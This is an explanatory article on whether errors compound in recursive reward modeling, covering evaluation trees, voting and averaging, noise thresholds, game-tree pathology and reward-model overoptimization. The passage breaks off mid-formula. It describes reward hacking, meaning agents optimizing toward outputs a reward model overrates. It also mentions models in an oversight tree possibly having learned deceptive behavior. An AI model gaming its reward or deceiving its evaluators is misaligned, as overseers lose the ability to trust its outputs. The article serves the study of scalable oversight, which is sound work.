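# Error Compounding in Recursive Reward Modeling

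## What recursive reward modeling is and why its errors might accumulate

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge on their own. People first train AI systems on small evaluation jobs, such as summarizing a long text or checking its grammar. They then use those systems to help judge the work of a system learning a larger task, and that system may later help them judge work on a still larger one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, described the method as a research direction and warned that it might fail. They also left open whether the mistakes of earlier systems grow as later ones build on them. This question matters because the method is meant for tasks where no person can tell from the result that something has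 gone wrong.

### Reward models

In reinforcement learning a system called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. A game of Go supplies the number, since somebody wins. Answering emails or running a business does not. Reward modeling fills the gap by learning the reward from people's judgments. For language models these are usually comparisons: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

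$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score, $y_w$ the response the person preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. If the model scores the preferred response two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13; if it scores that response two points lower, the loss rises to about 2.13. The loss depends on which response the person chose, not on which was in fact better, so a tired annotator's mistake affects the scores in the same way as a careful judgment. The guide lists such noise among the standard ways reward models go wrong.

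The agent then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Leike and colleagues wanted the reward model to keep training on user feedback while the agent learns, because an agent trained against a fixed reward model tends to find outputs that score well without being good (reward hacking). However, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that developers train most reward models once and then keep them fixed, although repeated optimization changes the responses those models have to score.

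The arrangement is attractive because the person only has to recognize good work. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike said that he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, though he could not do one himself. The 2018 proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. It also assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough.

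Some outputs are still too hard for an unaided person to evaluate, however. Leike and colleagues' examples include x86 machine code, a folded protein, and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* notes that models already write vast amounts of code, and that people may come to face millions of lines too complicated for them to parse. On other tasks, people willingly give a verdict but tend to get it wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn the same flaw.

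### How the recursion works

The 2018 proposal's remedy is to give the evaluator assistants trained by the same method. In step 1, the user trains an agent, $A_1$, with ordinary reward modeling on a task the user can judge unaided. In step 2, $A_1$ helps the user judge a second agent, $A_2$, which is learning a harder task. The user's assisted judgments train a reward model, which in turn trains $A_2$. In general, $A_{k-1}$ assists while the user trains $A_k$. The assistance might be a summary, background information, an interpretation of the new agent's internal workings, or the answer to a sub-problem the user has split off. Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train the agents jointly, and allowed that they might all be copies of one model.

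Recursive reward modeling works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. Leike repeated the reasoning in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that assistance makes the person's evaluation easier, and that the assistant is also easier to evaluate because its job is itself evaluation.

The paper's main illustration is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it, the user would have to read each novel from end to end, which is slow and expensive. Assistants therefore summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarize how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs. With the reports in hand, the user gives a verdict on the novel:

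```
Verdict on the novel
├── Plot summary
├── Spelling and grammar check
├── Summary of character development
└── Assessment of the prose
```

The verdict at the top is the root of the tree. The four evaluations under it are leaves, meaning that they don't depend on any results below them. Depth is the number of levels below the root, here one, and width is the number of children under each node, here four. Suppose the user cannot tell whether a plot summary is faithful without rereading the book. The user could train more assistants to check the summary against individual chapters. The plot summary would then be a node, an evaluation that combines the results below it, and that branch would have a depth of two.

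A node also needs a combination rule, which turns its children's results into its own. Leike (2019) gave a very simple example in a set of slides. The output is a research paper, and the four questions are whether it is well written, whether it is novel, whether its experiments are correct, and whether its proofs are correct. Three answers of "yes" and one of "not applicable" produce a thumbs up.

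In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described how he would build such a tree for an agent that designs computer chips. He would write down what he cares about in a chip, such as its speed and its thermal properties, and define an evaluation task for each. If he could not judge a report on thermal properties, he would break that task down too, until he reached tasks he knew how to evaluate. He would then train the leaf agents first and move up a level only once he was happy with them. He guessed that a depth of "three, or five, or something like that" would be enough for a lot of tasks. Because consulting the whole tree about everything the main agent does would be impractical, a further model learns to predict what the tree would conclude, and its predictions serve as the reward. This model will also learn to predict the tree's systematic errors.

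Recursive reward modeling splits only the evaluation of the novel into pieces, while one agent still writes the whole book. Leike explained this in the comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the forum post that announced the paper, correcting the reading that many small agents share the writing.

Leike and colleagues require the decomposition to be exhaustive. If no branch covers some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, no leaf in the tree above covers whether the story is copied from an existing book, and copying a good novel is an easy way to get a coherent plot and smooth prose. Making the leaves more accurate would not help, because all four could be perfectly accurate and the verdict would still be wrong. Yudkowsky (2018) gave a sharper version of this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability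 amplification proposal*. It is simple to verify that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals.

The 2018 paper suggests finding omissions either by having $A_2$ propose a decomposition and $A_1$ point out what it leaves out, or by judging decompositions on their real-world results. Leike did not expect to need the first method soon. In the interview, he pictured human experts writing the decompositions by hand, with agents taking over only when the experts could no longer break down the tasks.

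### Two routes for an error

Suppose the novel tree has the extra level, so that $A_1$ checks plot summaries against chapters, $A_2$ writes the summaries and $A_3$ writes the novels. In one manuscript, a character dies in chapter 4 and is alive in chapter 30 without explanation. The summary omits this, and $A_1$ does not detect the omission.

At evaluation time, an omission in the summary leads the user to a wrong verdict. The user assumes the summary is faithful, finds the plot coherent and approves the novel. The error affects only that manuscript, and if somebody later spots the omission, they can correct the summary and judge the book again.

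The same mistake has a more lasting effect during training. The user's approval of the summary goes into $A_2$'s training data, and a few such approvals teach $A_2$ that a summary may skip over contradictions. It then writes summaries like this for other novels, including ones where $A_1$ would have made no mistake. The user judges $A_3$ with help from these summaries, so $A_3$ learns that contradictory plots are acceptable. Fixing $A_1$ at this point would not fix $A_2$ or $A_3$, which have already learned from the bad verdicts and would need to be retrained.

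Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, put the training-time route in formal terms. They write the reward at step $i$ as

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

where $M$ is the reward model, $S_i$ the current state and $D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}$ the feedback so far. A process $G$ generates the feedback from the agent's past behavior and from human preferences that nobody observes directly. In the recursive version the earlier agents are part of $G$. Their mistakes therefore enter the feedback together with the human's judgments, and the reward model has only the feedback to learn from.

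Something similar can happen without a tree. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems write code, the code enters public repositories, and the next generation of models trains on it. When AI systems also review the code, the decision to accept it can depend on the same distribution of outputs that is being fed back into training, and functional errors can carry over into later models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that acceptance scores can rise while errors are being reinforced and capability does not improve.

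### The open question and the argument by induction

Leike and colleagues had a theoretical reason for thinking that deeper hierarchies reach harder tasks. Suppose $A_2$ proposes a plan $x$, $A_1$ looks for the most serious weakness $y$ in it, and the user decides whether the plan survives. $A_2$ succeeds if some plan survives every possible objection ($\exists x \forall y.\, \varphi(x,y)$). Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier, which covers a wider class of problems. But this analogy with quantified formulas leaves out errors, because it assumes that $A_1$ finds the worst weakness whenever there is one and that the user judges $\varphi$ correctly. Paul Christiano, who had proposed a related scheme called iterated amplification, called the analogy loose in the thread under Vika's post because trained agents do not really find the best move at each step.

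The paper separately calls it "an important open question" whether mistakes by the narrower agent $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger mistakes in the training of $A_k$, or whether the training process can correct itself so that small mistakes fade. Leike and colleagues suggest two ways to get the better outcome. One is to use ensembles, in which several agents judge the same thing, so that one agent's mistake need not decide the result. This helps only to the extent that the agents err in different places. The other is to train agents to look for mistakes and counteract them, which works if those agents are reliable enough themselves. The paper mentions both ideas in a single parenthesis and doesn't estimate how much either would help.

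A year later Leike told the Future of Life Institute that little work had been done on the question. He first said that if the bottom level has a certain accuracy, the level trained on it will have a lower one, then softened this to "potentially". Part of the difficulty was finding a test task that was too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the systems of the day. He suggested simulating this with chess by having an amateur decide whether a position is checkmate while assistants color the threatened squares, but he thought there were easier ways to study training on slightly wrong feedback. By 2022 he was more hopeful about the method as a whole, writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that helping human evaluators had turned out to be easier than he expected.

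According to the 2018 paper, if reward modeling yields aligned agents and the accumulation of error can be bounded, one can argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned, much like a proof by induction. An agent is aligned if it behaves as the user intends. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Here the first step would be to show that $A_1$, whose work the user can judge directly, is aligned. The second would be to show that whenever $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, the user and $A_{k-1}$ together give feedback good enough to make $A_k$ aligned.

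Leike said that recursive reward modeling needs a bottom level where a human can simply look and give feedback, and he doubted that moral philosophy has one. Bowkis and colleagues object more broadly that recursive reward modeling and related methods assume a single human can judge every subtask clearly and correctly, when experts will still disagree about some subtasks in difficult research. Bowkis and colleagues do think decomposition is useful where the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of AI alignment research.

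In comments under Vika's post, Christiano listed three conditions for alignment to carry over from one agent to the next in iterated amplification, a framework that includes recursive reward modeling. A person and their aligned assistants must together form an aligned overseer. Training must preserve alignment, which he expected only if the overseer is smart enough relative to the agent being trained. The assistance must make the overseer that smart. If any of these conditions fails at one level, alignment does not carry over at that level, regardless of what happened at lower levels.

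Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, doubted that alignment remains the same property as it is passed from one agent to the next. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence the sending or receiving of messages. If an agent is safe on its current tasks with its current range of actions, its successor may be equally safe on those tasks but may not be safe on the new tasks it was built for. The inductive argument requires safety on the new tasks too. Yudkowsky similarly objected that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. Christiano agreed, but replied that his argument did not assume otherwise. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, which one tries to keep out at every stage. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, expanded recursive reward modeling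 into its full tree of humans and models and called its alignment "a very open question", partly because the models in the tree might have learned deceptive behavior during their own training.

Even granting all of this, "aligned" in practice means aligned to within some tolerance, so the induction depends on the error staying bounded. It gives the same guarantee at every level only if an assistant within the tolerance always produces a successor within the same tolerance. If each successor can be slightly worse than the last, the guarantee weakens with every level. That might be tolerable in a tree of depth three or five, depending on how much is lost at each level. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which still includes recursive oversight among its open directions, describes the more ambitious target of starting from an imperfect reward signal $R$,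 using assistants trained on it to build a better signal $R'$, and repeating the process to get $R''$ and so on. For that to work, errors would have to shrink from one round to the next.

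## When errors grow and when they shrink on the way up

Whether errors grow or shrink from one level to the next depends mostly on how a node combines its children's results. A simple model covers the main cases. Let $e(k)$ be the error rate at level $k$, counting up from the leaves at level 0:

$$e(k) = a\,e(k-1) + b$$

The carry-over, $a$, is the amount of error a level inherits per unit of error below it. The added error, $b$, is the error rate the level would have if everything below it were correct. In the novel example, $a$ reflects how often a faulty report leads the user to a wrong verdict, and $b$ reflects how often the user misjudges the book when all four reports are good.

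Suppose the leaves are wrong 1% of the time and every level adds another 1%.

| Level | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 3% | 4.75% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 5% | 13.2% |

When $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $b/(1-a)$ from any starting point. In the first column this limit is 2%, and leaves that were wrong 10% of the time would give errors of 6%, 4%, 3% and 2.5% at levels 1 to 4. When $a$ is above 1, the error grows geometrically, and at $a = 1.5$ each percentage point of error in the leaves adds about five points at level 4. Reducing leaf error therefore helps a lot in the third column and very little in the first, where the nodes' own mistakes soon make up most of the total.

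Even with a carry-over below 1, the error can settle at a level too high to be useful. Suppose each overseer in a chain passes on a yes or no from the one below and reverses it by mistake with probability $b$. A second reversal cancels the first, so $a = 1 - 2b$, which is below 1, but the error settles at $b/(1-a) = 1/2$, the error rate of a coin flip. John von Neumann worked through this case in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, using a circuit that has to remember a single pulse. If $b$ is 1%, a chain that starts out correct is wrong 2.9% of the time after three steps, 4.8% after five and 32% after fifty. With the three to five levels Leike guesses, the error rate of such a chain would stay well below one half.

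The model treats $a$ as one fixed number, but false passes and false fails usually have different carry-overs, and both can change with the error rate. How much they differ and change depends mostly on the combination rule. Work on debate uses a related quantity, the stability $\rho$, which is the largest factor by which small errors in subclaims can multiply.

### All must pass, or any may pass

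Many evaluations are checklists. A chip that overheats is no use however fast it is, so a node might pass the design only if all its children do. Suppose each leaf wrongly fails sound work with probability $q$, independently of the others. In a tree of width $w$ and depth $d$ there are $w^d$ leaves, and sound work wrongly fails with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^{w^d}$$

If $q$ is 2% and the width is five, the false fail rate at the root is 9.6% at depth one, 40% at depth two and 92% at depth three, where all 125 leaves have to be right. For small error rates, the carry-over $a$ roughly equals the width, so here it is about 5. To keep the root's false fail rate at 5% at depth three, a leaf could wrongly fail only about one sound item in 2,400.

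False passes become less likely with depth. Suppose the work has one flaw, which falls under one leaf, and that leaf misses flaws 2% of the time. The work passes only if this leaf misses the flaw and all the others pass their parts, so the probability of a false pass cannot exceed 2% at any depth. It is 1.8% at depth one and 0.16% at depth three, although the second figure is low mainly because almost nothing passes at that depth, good or bad. Rejecting good work is safer than passing flawed work, but a reward that rejects 92% of good novels would give the agent that writes them very little to learn from.

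An any-may-pass rule reverses the two results. A theorem needs only one correct proof, so a node might accept the theorem if any of five attempted proofs passes. If all five are flawed and each checker misses a flaw 2% of the time, the node accepts the theorem 9.6% of the time. Nesting the rule once raises this to 40%, and nesting it twice raises it to 92%. These are the same rates as before, but they now measure false passes. A theorem with one correct proof among the five is wrongly rejected at most 2% of the time.

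A rule in between, such as requiring four passes out of five, cuts false fails at a single node from 9.6% to 0.4%. However, work with one flawed part then passes about 92% of the time, even when the leaf for that part detects the flaw. The rule is sensible if the work can survive one bad part, but otherwise it only replaces false fails with false passes.

All these figures assume independent errors. If the leaves all wrongly failed the same 2% of sound works, the root of an all-must-pass tree would fail only those works, so false fails would stay at 2% at every depth. Shared errors reduce false fails in this case, but they increase missed flaws when several leaves could catch the same one. If each leaf misses a flaw 2% of the time, two independent leaves both miss it 0.04% of the time, while two leaves with identical blind spots both miss it 2% of the time.

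The carry-over also shows how much easier the pieces of a task have to be before splitting it is worthwhile. Going one level deeper replaces a leaf with a node that has leaves of its own. With a width of five and an all-must-pass rule, the new leaves must wrongly fail sound work less than a fifth as often as the old leaf did to avoid increasing false fails. If the old rate was 2%, the new one must be under 0.4%, and lower still if the new node adds mistakes of its own. Recursive reward modeling assumes that narrower tasks are easier to judge, but in a tree like this they have to become easier faster than their number grows.

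### Averages

When the children return scores, the node can average them. Let $\sigma$ now stand for the standard deviation of one child's error, which is roughly its typical size. Let $c$ be the correlation between any two children's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The sum of $n$ errors has a variance made up of $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $c\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

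$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-c}{n} + c\right)$$

With $c = 0$, the typical error of the average falls as $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If each evaluator is typically off by 10 points on a hundred-point scale, the average of five evaluators is typically off by 4.5 points, the average of 25 by 2, and the average of 125 by 0.9. With $c = 0.25$, the same numbers of evaluators give errors of 6.3, 5.3 and 5.1 points. The error can never fall below $\sigma\sqrt{c}$, here 5 points, however many evaluators one adds, and most of the possible reduction comes from the first few.

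Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator scores confident prose 5 points too high, the average of a thousand evaluators is also 5 points too high. The spread of their scores won't reveal the bias either, since they can agree closely and all be wrong.

When each node averages the results from its children, little of the error from lower levels reaches the top of the tree. If the errors are independent and each node has $w$ children, each level divides the variance from below by $w$ and adds the variance of its own noise. If every node in a tree of width five adds noise of 3 points, the typical error settles near 3.4 points, and most of it comes from the root.

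Averaging shrinks real differences along with the noise. Suppose one leaf finds a fatal flaw and gives 0 where it would otherwise have given 100. With a width of five, the root's score drops by 20 points at depth one, 4 points at depth two and 0.8 at depth three. At depth three, the drop is smaller than the noise that remains after averaging 125 independent evaluators who are each 10 points off. An average can therefore have a very small typical error and still pass nearly everything with a single fatal flaw. Averaging suits qualities that can make up for one another, such as prose and pacing, better than the correctness of a proof.

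### Majority votes, and voters that make mistakes

Now let three evaluators answer the same yes-or-no question, each wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

If three evaluators err independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. A second round of voting among three such majorities lowers the error rate to 0.23%. The first round leaves 28% of the original error rate and the second leaves about 8% of what remained, so each round removes a larger share. When evaluators are wrong more than half the time, voting raises the error rate. An error rate of 60% rises to 65% after one round and 72% after two.

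That second case matters even for evaluators who are usually right, because difficulty varies from item to item. Suppose each evaluator is wrong 60% of the time on 15% of items and 1.2% of the time on the rest. Overall, each is still wrong 10% of the time, as before. Voting almost eliminates the errors on the easy items but adds to those on the hard ones, so the total error rate goes from 10% to 9.8% after one round and 10.7% after two. Although the evaluators never consult one another, their errors are correlated, with $c$ at about 0.49, because they find the same items hard.

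The value of $c$ alone doesn't determine how much a vote helps. Suppose instead that the three evaluators give the same answer on a random 49% of items and answer independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.49, but the majority is now wrong 6.3% of the time. The benefit of a vote depends on whether there are items that most evaluators get wrong, and real judges do tend to err on the same items.

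So far the vote count itself has been perfect. In a hierarchy the node that combines the answers is another person or model, and can also be wrong. This was von Neumann's main problem. He wanted to know whether one can build a reliable machine when every component, including those that correct errors, sometimes fails. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he expected the answer to be yes, because brains carry out long computations reliably with noisy parts. If the combining step reverses its result with probability $\eta$, the error rate after one vote is

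$$\varepsilon' = \eta + (1-2\eta)(3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3)$$

(von Neumann used the two Greek letters the other way round.) The result can't be better than $\eta$, since the last component has nothing above it to correct its mistakes. For $\eta$ below 1/6, repeated voting takes any starting error under one half to the same level:

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-6\eta}{1-2\eta}}\right)$$

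At $\eta = 5\%$, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 7.5%, 6.5% and 6.1% over three rounds, and settles near 5.9%. It settles near 11% at $\eta = 8\%$ and near 31% at $\eta = 15\%$. When $\eta$ is 1/6 or higher, the error rate approaches one half regardless of the error rate at the leaves. At $\eta = 20\%$, for example, an initial 10% rises to 22%, 27% and 31% over three rounds.

The 1/6 threshold comes from the case where the three evaluators are barely better than chance. A perfect vote then multiplies their advantage by 1.5, and a faulty count multiplies the result by $1 - 2\eta$. The advantage grows only if the product of these two factors exceeds 1, which requires $\eta$ to be below 1/6.

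Later theorems showed that cleverer designs cannot get around such limits. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, summarizes them for what engineers call formulas, circuits in which each gate feeds exactly one other gate. These are trees, like the hierarchies here. Nicholas Pippenger gave the first upper bound on the noise a tree can tolerate. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller then proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for gates with three inputs. William Evans and Leonard Schulman extended the result to every odd number of inputs $k$:

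$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2^{k-2}}{k\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}}$$

The threshold is 23.3% for gates with five inputs. For gates with two inputs, Unger showed that it is about 8.9%. At or above that noise level, a tree of two-input gates can be reliably better than chance only for functions that depend on a limited number of inputs, however many gates are added.

These thresholds apply to components that fail at random, independently of each other and of their own earlier failures. A human judge who misunderstands a proof will probably misunderstand it again the next day, so the thresholds don't show that human judges can safely be wrong one time in six.

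Voting reduces error only when the inputs should all be the same. When the inputs answer different questions, von Neumann could guarantee only that a gate's error is at most $\eta + 3\varepsilon$, a carry-over of 3. He concluded that a long series of such steps makes any accuracy impractical or impossible. The reports on a novel's plot, grammar, characters and prose answer different questions, so a vote among them cannot correct a mistake in one.

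Von Neumann's solution was to build three copies of everything and vote on the copies between steps. This worked for any circuit, but only if each component failed less than 0.73% of the time, far below 1/6. Keeping the final error to 2% required components that failed at most 0.41% of the time. The number of components also roughly tripled with each level of depth, and he called the procedure impractical before turning to designs that carry each message on a large bundle of wires. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes alternating stages of computation and error correction as the hallmark of his construction, and gives separate thresholds for removing noise and for computing.

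The same alternation would greatly reduce false fails in the all-must-pass tree above. Suppose three independent copies evaluate every leaf and every node below the root, with a vote on each result. With perfect voting, the false-fail rate at depth three drops from 92% to about four in a million. If each vote goes wrong 1% of the time, the rate drops only to 15%. Both versions use 3,375 leaf evaluations instead of 125, and both depend on the copies being independent, which is hard to arrange when they are runs of one model.

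### Minimum and maximum in turn

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, all-must-pass takes the minimum of the children's results and any-may-pass takes the maximum. Alternating the two gives the tree of a two-player game such as chess. A player can force a win if some move leaves the opponent with no good reply. Leike and colleagues' theoretical argument uses a scheme of plans and objections with the same structure, since a plan succeeds if it survives every objection.

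Chess programs usually cannot search to the end of the game, so they look a certain number of moves ahead, apply a rough evaluation to the positions there, and pass the values back up by taking minimums and maximums. In practice, programs that look further ahead play better. In 1980 the computer scientist Don Beal tried to explain this with a simple mathematical model, but in his model the values passed back up were somewhat less reliable than the rough evaluations. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, quotes Beal calling the result "disappointing."

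Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in an actual game, one that Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. Two players start with a large board whose squares are marked 1 or 0 at random. They take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, and the last remaining square decides who wins. To evaluate a position, the program counts the squares marked 1. Nau calculated how often it would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. He then simulated a second game with the same rules but a different way of filling the board, so that positions close together in the tree tended to have similar values. With 14 moves left to play, the results were:

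| Moves searched | Correct choices, independent siblings | Correct choices, similar siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In the first game, searching 12 moves ahead was no better than tossing a coin, although searching 13 or more reaches the end of the game and always gives the right answer. The deeper searches used better evaluations, whose accuracy rose from 60% with 14 moves left to 95% with three, so worse evaluations further down don't explain the poor result.

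The formulas in Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (2004) show where the errors come from. Let $p$ be the share of lost positions that the program takes for wins, and $q$ the share of won positions that it takes for losses, in both cases from the viewpoint of the player to move. Let $k$ be the share of positions that are lost. With two moves available at each turn and $k$ the same at every level, they reduce to

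$$p' = 1 - (1-q)^2, \qquad q' = 2k\,p(1-q) + \frac{k^2}{1-k}\,p^2$$

A lost position looks won if the program mistakes either reply for a loss for the opponent, so $p'$ is roughly twice $q$. A won position looks lost only if the program misjudges every winning move. But $k$ stays constant only at 0.382, where 76% of won positions have just one winning move, so $q'$ is still about three quarters of $p$. Over two levels the errors grow by a factor of about 1.5, a carry-over of 1.24 per level. If both error rates start at 2%, their average is 3.0% after two levels, 4.5% after four and 6.6% after six. Luštrek reports that the average eventually approaches 50%.

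Now suppose that sibling positions always have the same true value. A won position then has two winning moves, so each serves as a backup for the other. The program gets the position wrong only if it misevaluates both, so $q'$ is only $p^2$. Starting again from 2%, the average error after two levels is about 0.1%.

This dependence differs from the correlation $c$. It helps because the siblings have similar true values but independent evaluation errors. If the errors were shared too, the second winning move would not work as a backup, because the program would misjudge it whenever it misjudged the first.

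In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) proved that, under certain conditions on the evaluation, deeper search becomes harmful in any tree that is wide enough. The values passed up the tree cluster at the top of the scale until all the moves look the same and the program has to choose at random. In simulations of the independent game with seven moves left, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised correct choices from 76% to 81% when there were two options per turn, but lowered them from 59% to 54% when there were five. In the game with similar siblings, deeper search helped at every width Nau tried.

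Researchers disagreed about whether similarity explains the success of chess programs. Pearl accepted that strong enough dependence would remove the effect but doubted that chess has such dependence, since a player can ruin almost any good position with one bad move. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) give some support to this doubt in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They used a strong chess engine to estimate how often a move other than the best one changes who is winning. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of such moves did.

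Pearl's explanation was that real games contain traps, positions where the game ends early, so the evaluation is certain. Scattering such endings at random through his model removed the harm from deeper search. Nau reports that without them, the evaluation error had to fall by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid this harm. An experiment in Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) is consistent with this explanation. Deeper search made a program play worse when its evaluation detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it also detected them higher up. In a hierarchy of evaluators, the nearest equivalent would be branches that end in a conclusive check anyone can do, such as running a program to see whether it crashes.

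Beal's model and the simple formulas above allow only wins and losses, and this restriction also affects whether errors grow. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) replaced wins and losses with real numbers and kept the noise in the evaluation constant. Deeper search then reduced the error, even though siblings were no more similar than the model already implied. Positions further down the tree can be clearly won or clearly lost, and a fixed amount of noise seldom turns one into the other. When the model allowed only a few distinct values, deeper search increased the error again. This is a reason to pass scores up a tree instead of verdicts, provided the evaluators can tell the different scores apart.

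Graded scores, however, can become biased as they are passed up. Sadikov and colleagues tested this in the chess endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate. They added symmetric noise to these numbers and searched up to 32 half-moves ahead. The values passed back up were consistently too optimistic for the side with the rook. That side picks the smallest of several noisy numbers, which is usually one that the noise has made too small. The opponent picks the largest number at the next level, but this did not cancel the bias because most of the numbers available were already too low.

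Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the bias, deeper search improved the evaluations, as long as the initial noise was moderate. Deeper search also improved the program's play, even without the correction, because the bias shifted the scores of all the available moves by about the same amount and left their order mostly intact. A hierarchy of evaluators might benefit in the same way when it compares two novels using the same tree. It would not if it had to decide whether a single novel is good enough to accept, because a score that is too high can lead it to accept a bad book.

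Averaging instead of taking minimums and maximums does not reliably avoid the harm from deeper search. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It values a position by the average result of the lines of play explored below it. They proved that in games where every wrong move is fatal, more search can lead to worse decisions even if each position is evaluated perfectly. This happens when the program spreads its search widely enough over both good and bad moves. Deep in the tree, the proportion of wins is nearly the same below a winning move as below a losing one, so their averages are almost equal.

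## Errors that training finds and errors that judges share

The arithmetic so far treated an evaluator's error rate as fixed, like the failure rate of an electrical component. But in recursive reward modeling, the agent learns from the evaluator's scores, so it moves towards outputs that the evaluator scores too highly. Training therefore acts as a search for the evaluator's errors, and there was no such search in von Neumann's case. The evaluators in a hierarchy are also likely to be language models with similar training, which tend to fail on the same inputs, so averaging their scores or taking a vote removes less error than it would if their errors were independent.

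### Why selection favors overrated work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. A model writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so the reward model is unbiased across all outputs.

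The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 3.5 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for about 1.8 points of the winner's lead. The winner is better than a typical output, but its error is larger than that of 96% of outputs. Choosing by an error-free score would have given an output with quality about 2.5 points above average.

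Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If a score is $s$ points above average, the expected quality is

$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

points above average, where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. Halving the spread of the errors in the example reduces the winner's error to about 0.6 points, while doubling it raises the error to 4.5. The error also grows with the number of candidates, from 1.1 points at N = 10 to 2.3 at N = 1,000. The optimistic values in the chess endgame experiment had the same cause.

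In this simple model, choosing from more candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality. In practice it sometimes does.

### When more optimization makes the work worse

In an early example from Atari games, Borja Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues reproduced this result.

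Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and defined its scores as the true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against the proxies, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

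The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimized outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-N this divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which makes $d$ about 1.9 at N = 100 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

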